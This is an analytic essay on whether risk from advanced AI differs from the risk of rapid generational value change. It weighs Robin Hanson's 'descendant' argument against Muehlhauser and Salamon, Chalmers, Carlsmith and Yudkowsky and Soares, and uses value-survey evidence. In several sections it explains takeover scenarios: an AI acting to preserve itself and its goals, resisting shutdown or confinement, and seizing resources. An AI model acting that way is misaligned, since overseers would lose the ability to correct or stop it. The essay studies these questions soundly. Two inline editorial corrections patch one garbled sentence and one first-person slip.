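# Is the risk from advanced AI distinctive, or one instance of the risks of rapid change?

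## The claim that AI risk is only faster generational change

The risk from advanced artificial intelligence is that AI systems more capable than people could do humanity lasting harm, up to extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who worry about it mostly argue that software copies easily, may improve itself quickly, and comes with no guarantee that it will care about anyone. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most of these features of machines are irrelevant. In his view, people have long had successors who were stronger than they were and wanted different things, and faster change makes this old problem worse whether the successors are artificial or biological.

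A successor, broadly defined, is any later agent, such as a grandchild or a machine, that comes to hold more power than the people alive before it. Hanson's view implies that anyone alarmed by AI should either be about equally alarmed by fast change of any kind or accept both. Those who disagree should be able to identify a feature that machines have and human successors lack, and explain why it matters.

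Both positions appear in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of academic essays on the prospect of very rapid AI progress, which includes short replies to some chapters. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) wrote the chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI. Hanson's reply, about two pages long, follows their chapter.

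### What Muehlhauser and Salamon argued

Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as how well an agent can steer the world toward what it prefers, across many domains, relative to the resources it uses. They define an AI as a system that matches or exceeds humans on that measure in virtually every domain of interest. Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, doesn't qualify because it would be helpless if dropped in a pond, even with a month's warning. To avoid questions in the philosophy of mind, they leave consciousness out of the definition, since a system such as a chess program can pursue its goals without being conscious.

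They see no reason for machines to stop at the human level. Software is easy to copy. When the pharmacy chain CVS improves its prescription-ordering system, it can put the improvement into more than 4,000 stores, and AIs could share what they learn in much the same way. Machines could also be far more consistent than people, who make plans, such as diets, and then fail to stick to them. A good enough AI could design AI, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Several AIs might work together on the next generation, or a single program might rewrite itself.

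Arithmetic shows why such a process might start slowly and then accelerate sharply. Suppose machines do a fraction *f* of the work of AI design instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Moving from 50% to 51% automation raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.04. Moving from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100, and at 100% the human bottleneck is gone. Muehlhauser and Salamon credit this point about bottlenecks to Hanson. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years.

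Muehlhauser and Salamon deliberately leave open how fast the intelligence explosion would go and whether it would happen in one place or everywhere. Hanson calls the sudden, single-system version "foom". In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) later called Hanson one of the most informed critics of that scenario, in which a small team with globally tiny resources finds one big innovation and quickly gets far ahead of everyone else. Much of the later argument depends on whether the worry about AI requires foom to be true.

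Muehlhauser and Salamon compare our position, if machines come to surpass us by a wide margin, to that of the apes who watched humans invent fire, farming, writing and guns and then take over the planet. They note that no single ape saw all of this happen, whereas a person might see machines become dominant within one lifetime. Such machines would be better than us at manufacturing, gathering resources, science, social skill and strategy, and we could no more negotiate with them than chimpanzees or dolphins can negotiate with us.

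Muehlhauser and Salamon follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in denying that great intelligence brings good intentions with it. If it did, none of this would matter much. In their view, intelligence can serve any goal, and a smarter AI gets better at pursuing the goals it already has. Staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming smarter, and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly any goal. The pursuit of resources is dangerous even if the AI doesn't hate anybody, because people are, in a phrase Muehlhauser and Salamon borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "made of atoms it can use for something else". Unless someone builds in a concern for what humans value, the AI may destroy both humans and what they value as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

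An AI does not start with human values, so someone has to build them in. Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what the people it should serve want. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who have challenged the viability of alignment, use the phrase "alignment survival story" for a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because alignment succeeded. Value loading is the engineering problem within alignment of getting the intended values into the system. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it might be extraordinarily difficult. Human preferences are complicated, and a small omission in writing them down could ruin the result. Letting the AI learn them from reward and punishment may be no easier. Many designs may not have a clear "slot" where a programmer could put a goal.

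### Hanson's reply

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reprints Hanson's reply in full. In the reply, Hanson accepts much of the worry but denies that it has much to do with AI.

The argument starts with capacity, a group's total power to get things done, whether through intelligence, numbers, wealth or tools. Human capacity has risen throughout history, which first allowed populations to grow and lately has also made people richer. The rise has sped up in jumps, the largest at the transitions from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. Values have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity did. Many of the early changes in values were genetic, while most are now cultural. Because lifespans have stayed constant or grown, people see more change in both capacity and values in their lifetimes than they used to.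 Older people increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike.

If values change at speed *v* and two generations coexist for *L* years, their values can drift apart by roughly *v* × *L* in that time. If *v* rises and *L* doesn't shrink, the gap widens. The same reasoning applies to capacity. The argument's weakest premise is that values change faster when capacity does, which Hanson states in one sentence and doesn't support with data.

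Hanson then quotes the central passage of Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, replacing "AI" with "descendant" and "humans" with "we". Their warning about an AI that nobody had programmed to preserve what humans value becomes a warning about a descendant that nobody has programmed to preserve what we value, and it still reads like a reasonable fear. Hanson concludes that the talk of machines was mostly irrelevant, and that what matters is whether descendants could have more capacity and differing values. He uses "descendant" broadly, for more or less anything that originates from us and carries on something of our form.

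The altered sentence still makes sense with "descendant" in it, but it is much less true of actual children. Nobody programs children to preserve what their parents value. Parents have long tried to imprint their values, with what Hanson himself describes as modest success, yet very few children go on to destroy everything their parents cared about. Children start out with most of what they need to develop human values. Any proposed parallel to AI should be tested the same way, by swapping the words and checking whether the result is still true.

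In Hanson's quotation, humans cannot negotiate because they "could not offer anything of value" that the machines could not produce more effectively. Those words aren't in the printed chapter, which uses the example of chimpanzees and dolphins instead. Hanson may have been quoting an earlier version that Muehlhauser had posted online as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import’*. The change in wording affects the argument somewhat. Plenty of humans have had nothing to sell but could still appeal to law or pity, whereas a chimpanzee can't take part in the bargaining at all. The printed version describes a gap between species, which is harder to treat as a difference between parents and children.

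The second half of Hanson's reply criticizes the proposed remedy. Muehlhauser and Salamon want descendants with transparent designs and stable, desirable goals, and they want work on goals to come before work on power. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism". Political totalitarians try to prevent unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail, and will give up economic growth to keep that control. Value totalitarians, he says, would similarly control everything related to values to prevent unwanted value change, and would hold back growth in capacity until they felt sure of success. Hanson doubts the plan could work, because it needs transparent AI to be among the early and efficient kinds, and it needs either every team to agree on good values or the first successful team to have good values and then stop all the others. Even if the plan could work, he distrusts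 the concentration of power it would require. He says that we teach children values but are revolted by the thought of brainwashing them so thoroughly that they can never question what they were taught.

"Totalitarian" is a loaded word for Muehlhauser and Salamon, who mostly recommend that safety research outpace capability research. But the charge has some basis, because in the same chapter they write that a friendly AI with enough lead time "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs", and they count this in its favour. A single system that permanently decides which other minds may exist is close to what Hanson fears. Hanson does end by allowing that value totalitarianism is among the responses people should consider.

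### The replies posted with the reprint

The person who posted the reprint on LessWrong didn't endorse it, but wanted to find out where the two camps actually disagree. They added a short reply on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf, which was that we can call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child", but nobody would conclude that we should treat viruses the way we treat children. Someone who wants to apply conclusions about children to AI has to show that AI resembles children in the respects that matter, and calling AI a "descendant" isn't enough to show that.

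This seems right to me-free readers of either camp, and Hanson's substitution does lean on the word.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should read: "The point is sound, and Hanson's substitution does lean on the word."]

The same post also responds to the charge of brainwashing. Suppose one approach to building AI yields a system friendly to humans and another yields an unfriendly one. Choosing either design shapes the system that gets built and denies the other its existence, so if choosing the friendly one counts as brainwashing, choosing the unfriendly one does too. Builders determine what the system is like either way, and they are still responsible if they avoid looking at what they are choosing. This is a good answer to the brainwashing charge, because brainwashing requires a mind that already has its own commitments to override, but it doesn't address Hanson's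 worry about concentrated power.

One commenter objected that Hanson had no idea how big "mindspace", the range of possible minds, is. The commenter argued that human generations disagree about which god to believe in, or whether it's all right to kill enemies and who those enemies are, but not about whether to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing hardware. New generations also haven't typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. If Hanson expects AI to stay within the human range, the commenter added, the dispute is factual. I think that factual question deserves the most emphasis.

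[Correction: delete the last sentence of the paragraph above, which slips into the first person.]

However, a huge range of possible minds is dangerous only if the way people build AI is likely to produce minds very different from ours.

Another reply concerns brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Hanson had complained that Muehlhauser and Salamon were wary even of these. The commenter thought Hanson had misread them, and that they meant only AI loosely inspired by the brain. Hanson had read them correctly, since they name whole brain emulations among the designs that may lack a clear place to specify goals. But the commenter's main point still holds. Nobody would have to give an emulation human values, as they would an AI built from scratch, because it copies a person who already has them.

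### Five premises

The case for AI risk in this exchange comes apart into five premises about a successor:

1. It has greater capacity than the people before it.
2. Its values diverge from theirs.
3. It arrives while they are still alive.
4. It doesn't depend on them for what it wants.
5. They have little chance of correcting it if it goes wrong.

Hanson's historical trends support the expectation that new generations will be more capable than older ones, diverge from them in values, and overlap with them in time. These conditions are enough for conflict but not for catastrophe, because old people who dislike the young usually go on living among them in reasonable safety. The conflict becomes deadly when AIs don't depend on humans and mistakes can no longer be corrected, and none of the trends Hanson lists leads to either condition.

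Hanson had proposed handling conflict with machines through familiar devices such as contracts, in which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers answered that the comparison with human generations fails because machines would be much more powerful than humans. Humans may have too little to offer to make such contracts worthwhile for the machines, and the machines may have little incentive to respect human law. Whether they respect it depends heavily on their values, so contracts can't replace the work of getting those values right.

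In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson replied that a gap that size makes sense only under foom. If civilisation instead sped up so that the next 300 years held as much change as the last 100,000, he argued, generations would also come faster, and each would have roughly the power of the one just before it. Our ancestors were also hopelessly weak compared with people many generations later, but they managed because adjacent generations were close in power. Hanson sees no reason why the same events should go worse when they happen in less time.

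In the arithmetic above, Hanson keeps neighbouring generations close by letting the spacing between them shrink as *v* rises, but a human with an ordinary lifespan would then live alongside many generations of successors and end up far from the newest. Hanson anticipates this objection and asks whether conflict between generations would suddenly become unmanageable if a tiny fraction of each generation had itself preserved in plastic and woke up over the next thousand generations. It probably wouldn't for the society that wakes them, but the sleepers would depend on their hosts' goodwill, and with AI all of humanity would be in the sleepers' position.

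The remaining question is whether people could correct an AI that goes wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that we may not get a second chance, because an AI will try to keep its goals unchanged, and any attempt to confine it or shut it off would pit human intelligence against a superior one. Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, assumes that many suppliers sell similar AIs that improve gradually. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. Hanson admits that an AI running an army could do substantial damage before its government cut off supplies, but he replies that human officers stage coups too, and that rival AIs would hold it in check while AI advisers helped the humans. This is a decent reply to the scenario of one machine against the world, but it assumes that the advisers are really on our side, and ensuring that is the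 alignment problem.

Hanson concedes that the answer would change if AI appeared all at once in one place, a scenario known as "foom". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he calls the case for early safety work perfectly plausible in that scenario, but thinks people overrate its odds. Otherwise he would wait, since nobody in the year 1000 could usefully have founded a field to study nuclear war. That comparison relied on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now seems much less likely.

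### Three meanings of "distinctive"

People who ask whether AI risk is distinctive may be asking about its mechanism, its degree or its remedy, and the answers can differ.

AI risk could be distinctive in its mechanism, meaning that AI creates danger in a way that human successors don't. The clearest candidate is value loading, the process of giving a machine its values, because children inherit human dispositions while machines have to get theirs some other way. Even so, this difference might not matter if machines end up with values no further from ours than our great-great-grandchildren's would have been.

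AI risk could differ from the risk of earlier generational change in degree, arising in the same way but going further or faster. Muehlhauser and Salamon make a claim of this kind in a footnote answering an earlier version of Hanson's argument. They say that past conflicts between generations could wipe out particular peoples, whereas this one could end the human species. Hanson doesn't address this point in his reply. He might say that a species with thriving descendants hasn't simply ended, but that is reassuring only if the descendants carry on something we value, so the disagreement again depends on how far values diverge.

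Some claim that AI calls for a different response from other kinds of rapid change. Hanson consistently argues against this. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he complains that an obsession with how much robot values differ from ours distracts people from worrying effectively, and he would rather have humans and robots keep the peace through the same institutions. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he adds that people who fear that AI will push culture and institutions out of a safe range are afraid of change in general, and should try to slow all of it. But his 2012 reply to Chalmers also grants that designing a successor's values in advance seems feasible only if the successor is an AI. Parents never had that option, so even a danger that AI shares with every other kind of rapid change might have a remedy that only AI allows.

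## How far human values would drift without AI

Hanson thinks that even if nobody ever builds advanced AI, our human descendants will come to want things that would appal us. This is usually called value drift, meaning change over time in what the most influential agents want that doesn't come from reflection earlier agents would endorse. A society's values drift if it gives up music because two generations were too busy fighting a war to learn any, but not if it gives up slavery because its members thought harder about it.

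Hanson's comparison between AIs and grandchildren works only if human values would change greatly without AI. If people in 500 years would still want roughly what people want now, an AI with entirely different values would be a new kind of problem.

### Hanson's argument from 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Hanson described the history of human values as something like a random walk, in which each step is independent of the ones before, so he saw no obvious limit to how far values could drift. He said values change mostly because new people replace old ones, and asked why new humans with new values should be less of a problem than new AIs with new values. He granted that an AI could in principle have any values, but he expected early systems to stay fairly close to human ones because they would take over jobs that humans used to do.

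By April 2023 ChatGPT had alarmed many people, and Hanson thought they mostly feared the future in general. He now based his argument on three assumptions: that humans are culturally very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He based the last assumption on past jumps in economic growth. Together, these assumptions imply that our descendants will soon have very different values and more power than we do, and may well arrive while we are still alive.

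If change came fifty times faster than it does now, forty years would bring as much of it as 2,000 years at today's pace. Customs could change more between a person's retirement and death than they have since ancient Rome, because change was slower than it is now for most of that period. Hanson hoped older minds might be allowed to live quietly off their investments, but he didn't think anyone could count on it.

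This argument depends heavily on the fiftyfold speed-up, and it's unclear that a world without AI would have one. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several conversations about AI that Hanson recorded in 2023. In one, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had trouble even imagining Hanson's comparison case, in which technology keeps advancing but never toward AI. If the speed-up depends on AI, human values would drift at something like today's pace without it, and forty years of shared life would bring forty years of change, which people have already lived through.

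### Drift with and without a tether

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, disagreed with Hanson about how plastic human values are. He thought that human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, and that AI systems needn't share those biases.

Let *x* be a society's position on some scale of values, measured from a human default, and let each generation add a random push ε of typical size *s*. On a pure random walk,

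*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + ε,

and after *n* generations the society is typically about *s*√*n* from where it started. That distance grows for ever. Now suppose that biology pulls each generation back by a fraction *k* of its distance from the default:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*x*ₙ + ε.

The typical distance then levels off at *s*/√(1 − (1 − *k*)²). Even a weak pull of *k* = 0.1 keeps it to about 2.3*s*, whereas with no pull it reaches 10*s* after 100 generations.

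After two generations, however, the free walk has typically gone 1.41*s* and the tethered one 1.35*s*. We couldn't tell them apart using surveys that cover only a few decades, and we have no surveys from ancient societies. So even if past values look like a random walk, that is weak evidence that they have no limit. The speed of change also matters much less if there is a tether. Fifty times as many generations' worth of change would take a free walk about seven times as far, but a tethered walk would only reach the edge of its range sooner.

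Hanson's own account of history suggests that something limits how far human values drift. He told Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that humans began with forager values and acquired farmer values, such as respect for hierarchy and obedience, because farming required them. As wealth has relieved that pressure, people have partly reverted, keeping farmer values at work but returning to forager values at home, with more travel, art, democracy and promiscuity. If nothing pulled values in a particular direction, it would be a strange coincidence for rich people to return to habits their ancestors gave up thousands of years ago. Garfinkel's biological bias explains this more easily. The bias could still pull people to different values in different circumstances, and genetic engineering might weaken it, but an unlimited random walk seems to be the wrong model for people with ordinary human brains.

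### Four decades of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used data from 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. They chose 40 questions that appeared in every wave, scaled the answers from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. They then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages. If it grows from one wave to the next, countries' values are moving apart.

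Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, but the rapid divergence was mainly on questions about sex, death and authority. The spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The average spread across all the questions grew much less, by 0.004 per wave, or about 0.024 of the scale between the first wave and the seventh. On the questions with the most divergence, the growth flattened out after the fifth wave. This measure can't detect a change that all countries made together, so it may understate drift.

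Australia and Pakistan show how quickly an attitude can shift. When the survey first reached Australia, 39% of respondents named obedience as an important quality in a child, and in Pakistan 32% did. In the latest round the figures were 18% and 49%, so the gap had grown from seven points to 31. Acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. Hanson is right that culture can change what people want within one lifetime. But Australians still cared how their children turned out, even as they changed their minds about what turning out well involves.

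The surveys also cast some doubt on Hanson's premise that cultural change roughly keeps pace with technological and economic change. Wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, according to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a news summary of the same research. Yet acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, while the importance of teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev found that Western countries increasingly endorsed "emancipative" values, which favour the individual's freedom over obedience to the group. Endorsement stayed about level in Africa and Asia, even though Asia had some of the fastest economic growth in history during those decades.

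Other work with the same survey gives the premise more support. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural difference, describes analyses by the political scientist Christian Welzel in which emancipative values rose in almost every nation sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. Across 49 nations, growing wealth and a rise in these values each predicted the other. Welzel had to fill gaps in the early data by projecting each nation's later trend backwards, which would tend to make the trends look smoother and more universal than they were. Most likely, growth does change values, and local religion and history strongly influence the direction of the change. Hanson can use this to argue that nobody can predict our descendants' values, but it doesn't support a simple rule that fifty times the growth brings fifty times the drift.

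National averages also don't show how much generations differ in their values, which matters for conflict between them. If values change only because the young replace the old, old people end up surrounded by others whose values they dislike. That doesn't happen if people of all ages change together. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which studied attitudes to sexual freedom with data from 81 to 93 societies, therefore compared birth cohorts as well as countries and years. Hanson's picture of conflict depends on a gap between cohorts, and a national average can change a lot even when that gap is small.

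### What people agree on

Researchers find both differences and similarities between cultures, depending on which they look for. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) admit in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* that they had spent years on the differences before they checked for similarities. They asked people to rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), and grouped most of these values into ten types. For instance, benevolence covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty toward the people one is close to, and universalism covers justice and equality for everybody else.

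Schwartz and Bardi had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. In all three groups, benevolence came first on average, power came last, and self-direction and universalism were near the top. To check for disagreement between nations that the averages could hide, they correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations' ratings. The mean correlations were 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

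Africa was the main exception, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The data from some of these samples were unreliable, but the pattern was consistent enough that Schwartz and Bardi treated it as a real alternative ordering of values.

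Comparing teachers with students roughly compares two generations, since teachers are older. Their average ratings correlate at 0.93, so the two groups have almost the same order of priorities, yet they differ significantly on eight of the ten types of value. Teachers care more about security, tradition and conformity, and students care more about pleasure, excitement and independence.

Schwartz and Bardi compared societies that existed at about the same time, so their results can't rule out change over thousands of years. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, covered a wider range of ways of life by searching anthropologists' records of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession.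 The judgements were uniformly positive, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, equally often in every region of the world. A later review, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, criticises this account of morality for leaving out disgust and purity. That's a fair criticism of it as a complete theory, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the seven rules are widespread.

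Shared rules of this kind still permit atrocities. "Help your group" is compatible with massacring the group next door, and a slave owner can appeal to respect for possession. Both teams explain the constancy of these rules partly by people's need to cooperate to survive, so descendants who no longer needed one another might lose some of that constancy, even with the same genes. For the next several generations of ordinary humans, though, it is reasonable to guess that the rules about sex, gods and obedience will keep changing, and that people will still love their children and admire generosity.

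### Core values and the opinion of the ancients

Grace put a version of this guess to Hanson. She suggested that instrumental values, which people hold for the sake of something else, change a lot, while the core values beneath them, such as enjoying one's experiences, have changed much less. She wouldn't mind if her taste in food changed, but she would mind if she no longer wanted to eat food she likes.

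Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that nobody knows which human values are the core ones. People can't tell whether they want profits so that they will be liked, or want to be liked so that they will make profits. He also described a ladder of abstraction. Somebody might accept the loss of a song as long as hip hop survives, or the loss of hip hop as long as music does, or even the loss of music as long as there is something difficult and expressive that people enjoy. He could find no principle for choosing where to stop.

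This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to write human values down. It's a weaker reply to Grace, who didn't claim to know exactly what she valued. She didn't need to know that to be sure it would be missing from a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Even Hanson, in conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said he would be disappointed by a future of vast uniformity with nothing complex in it.

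Mowshowitz asked what people of the past would make of us. He thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after some initial shock, would find a lot to like in the modern world, and on reflection would accept most of our changes in values, including the end of slavery. Hanson answered that they would hate that we have abandoned their gods and stopped honouring family lineages, and that we talk back to our elders, put romance ahead of duty to family, and wreck nature on a grand scale. Mowshowitz thought much of this was less fundamental than it looked. People worshipped Apollo partly to get something in return, so an ancient who learned that worship didn't work might not miss it. Hanson doubted that most attitudes to marriage, war and death rested on practical reasons like that, and he didn't think argument had ever done much to change them.

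Nobody can run this experiment, and each man was probably right about some ancients. Mowshowitz also said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, though they aren't his. This is a more useful test than whether the ancients would approve of us, because it addresses how much a person living now would lose if human values drifted that far from ours. He thought the loss would not be very large. Someone more attached to modern liberties, or more likely to have been a slave in 2000 BC, might put it higher.

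*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), an essay on Hanson's views by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, takes up the same example. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancients didn't stop us from coming to be. Carlsmith objects that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more Greek. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, then preserving it for ever would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't rely on this argument, because he denies that reason drove most of the change. On his account, the Greeks would still be horrified after thinking it over, yet he recommends that we follow their example.

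### Does the case against AI condemn everyone?

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, reduces their case to two arguments. The first is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new surroundings. Evolution shaped us to eat and reproduce, yet we invented sucralose and contraception. So we can't predict what a powerful AI will want, and killing us would make most of the things it might want easier to get. The second is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare among possible states, so training is unlikely to produce them.

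Hanson objects that neither argument is specifically about machines, because selection and training change human descendants too. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us, because they will be stronger and we can't predict what they will want. If nobody believes this about grandchildren, something must be wrong with the reasoning.

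The premise about unpredictable wants applies only partly to humans. In comments on a repost of Hanson's article, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a rough detector will respond to a new thing with the same features. Erich Grunewald replied that this wouldn't have helped anyone foresee poetry, chess, comedy or monasteries. Grunewald seems right about the step from natural selection to human wants. But children have the same kind of brain as their parents, not one produced by a fresh run of evolution, and people have had thousands of years to see what that kind of brain comes to want.

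Critics of Hanson often point to the role of biology in shaping what children become. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argued that raising children mostly works because the structure and growth of the brain constrain what a child can learn to be. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* makes a similar point about genes, arguing that parents can reasonably prefer a child whose genes let it grow up to value friendship over one who could only ever value very large stacks of rocks.

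Whether strange wants lead to killing depends even more on which minds have them. Most of the things a mind could want may be easier to get with humanity out of the way, but most of the things humans want involve other humans, whether as lovers, customers, audiences or rivals to show off to. To get grandchildren who kill us by this route, Hanson has to assume that culture can make people want almost anything a mind could want. He does assume this, and says he sees much less difference in pliability between humans and AIs than others do. He also suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture is minor relative to DNA. The central disagreement is therefore over how far culture can change what people want. Going by the evidence from Schwartz and Bardi and from Curry and colleagues, culture has changed a great deal without carrying any known society very far from the shared priorities.

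The claim that joy is rare barely applies to human descendants, since they would inherit brains that already feel it. Hanson doubts the claim for AIs as well. He also doubts that all influence over a successor has to come early. For humans he is clearly right, because schools, employers, spouses and courts keep influencing people throughout their lives.

Hanson's objection defeats the careless claim that any mind that changes at all becomes worthless and murderous, but not the narrower claim about minds that start without human brains. A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* made the point with engines: most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine breaks it. A competent engineer's changes may be fine, while random changes to the blueprint will eventually ruin it. This reply preserves the argument about AI,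 but accepting it means accepting that random drift in humans would also be bad if it went on long enough.

Carlsmith's next essay on the subject gives Hanson stronger support. Yudkowsky has long held that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith's explanation is roughly that two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices but diverge across the far larger range of possibilities that a powerful optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the optimiser's own values may then be no better by the other set than one picked at random. The same reasoning applies to differences between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily spend eternity in a machine that fed them perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Utilitarians who want the most happiness get on well with utilitarians who only want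 the least suffering, but the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith thinks many people would rule the universe far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, and he doesn't conclude that most people would rule it terribly. Small differences in values become so dangerous only if someone can pursue one set of values to the extreme and nobody can object. No human generation has been in that position. A thousand years of drift among people who have to bargain with one another is therefore much less alarming than a small difference in the values of an agent that doesn't have to bargain.

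### If humans do drift that far

Hanson often explains fear of AI as a kind of tribalism. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his summary of the recorded conversations, he says the best single explanation for people's differing opinions is that some of them "other" the AIs more. As Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. On this account, both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism toward our own group.

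The argument depends on the claim that neither is true. Hanson defends it by arguing that AIs will be more like us, and future humans less like us, than we might think. He expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fit into jobs made for humans, and because law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because a system trained to fit into the economy may not have values like ours, and how training shapes an AI's values is itself a large question. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that laws protecting humans will hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

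Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates human drift too, but he grants it for the sake of argument. If our descendants would make a world that we would find worthless after full reflection, even without AI, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence it more. Human drift would be a second problem, and the problem of AI would remain. Even very large human drift would bear only on whether the future is good, not on whether AIs are more likely than our grandchildren to kill everyone now alive.

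Hanson told Mowshowitz that loyalty to one's own generation, or to humans over AIs, makes little evolutionary sense because it doesn't help one's genes or ideas spread in the long run. Mowshowitz gave a more down-to-earth defence of this favouritism. He said he uses being human as a proxy for many other things he cares about, and that he would be upset about his grandchildren too if they differed from him in the ways he expects AIs to. Favouritism based on a proxy is reasonable if the proxy is accurate, so the argument again depends on evidence about what AIs and humans are like.

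Hanson has since come to worry about human drift himself. He says that cultural evolution made humans powerful and that we have broken it (*Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*). In his account, many small cultures used to compete, and those with harmful customs shrank or disappeared. Now there are fewer distinct cultures, they are rich and mostly at peace, and bad customs can last a long time. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he observed that we are cautious about changing things on which much else depends, such as a political system, yet we change our most fundamental values with little caution. In *World Value Drift*, he took Jackson and Medvedev's findings as mildly good news because the rest of the world isn't copying the West, though he still thought there was far too little variety.

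This comes close to accepting Carlsmith's conclusion. When a critic asked in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* why it would be so bad for one culture to replace another, Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that would be lost. People who worry about AI say the same about humanity, but Hanson differs from them in what he wants done. He told Grace that he feared a civilisation so afraid of change that it would never leave the solar system, and that he would rather have strange descendants among the stars than familiar ones at home. He mainly objects that modern culture may be failing to adapt, and he doesn't want a central authority to choose values for everyone. Still, he no longer treats drift as something sensible people learn to accept.

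### Whether the young kill the old

Hanson asks people who fear AIs more than their human descendants how sure they are that the young wouldn't kill the old if human culture began to change very fast. He suggests, without giving a historical example, that descendants with different values might mislead their elders about their intentions and then take their property, and perhaps their lives, in a violent revolution.

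There are some precedents for the young killing the old, but they don't closely match Hanson's worry, which is about the rich and strong. Some foraging peoples abandoned or killed the very old when food ran short, but they did so out of poverty. During China's Cultural Revolution, students beat teachers to death, but they were encouraged by Mao Zedong, who was himself 72. It's hard to name a society in which a younger generation became richer and more capable than its parents and then killed them as a class, though many generations since the industrial revolution have had the chance. Armies and police forces consist largely of people who could easily overpower the old, yet rich countries have generally used their wealth to pay pensions.

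Hanson attributes this sort of peace to law and competition, and little of it to human goodwill. We can't tell from the historical record whether he is right, because old people have had goodwill as well as law and competition on their side. The moral rules that Curry and colleagues found everywhere include helping kin, deferring to superiors and respecting prior possession, which are close to the rules an old person with savings would want. Law also depends on people to enforce it, and concern for their own parents may be part of why they protect the old.

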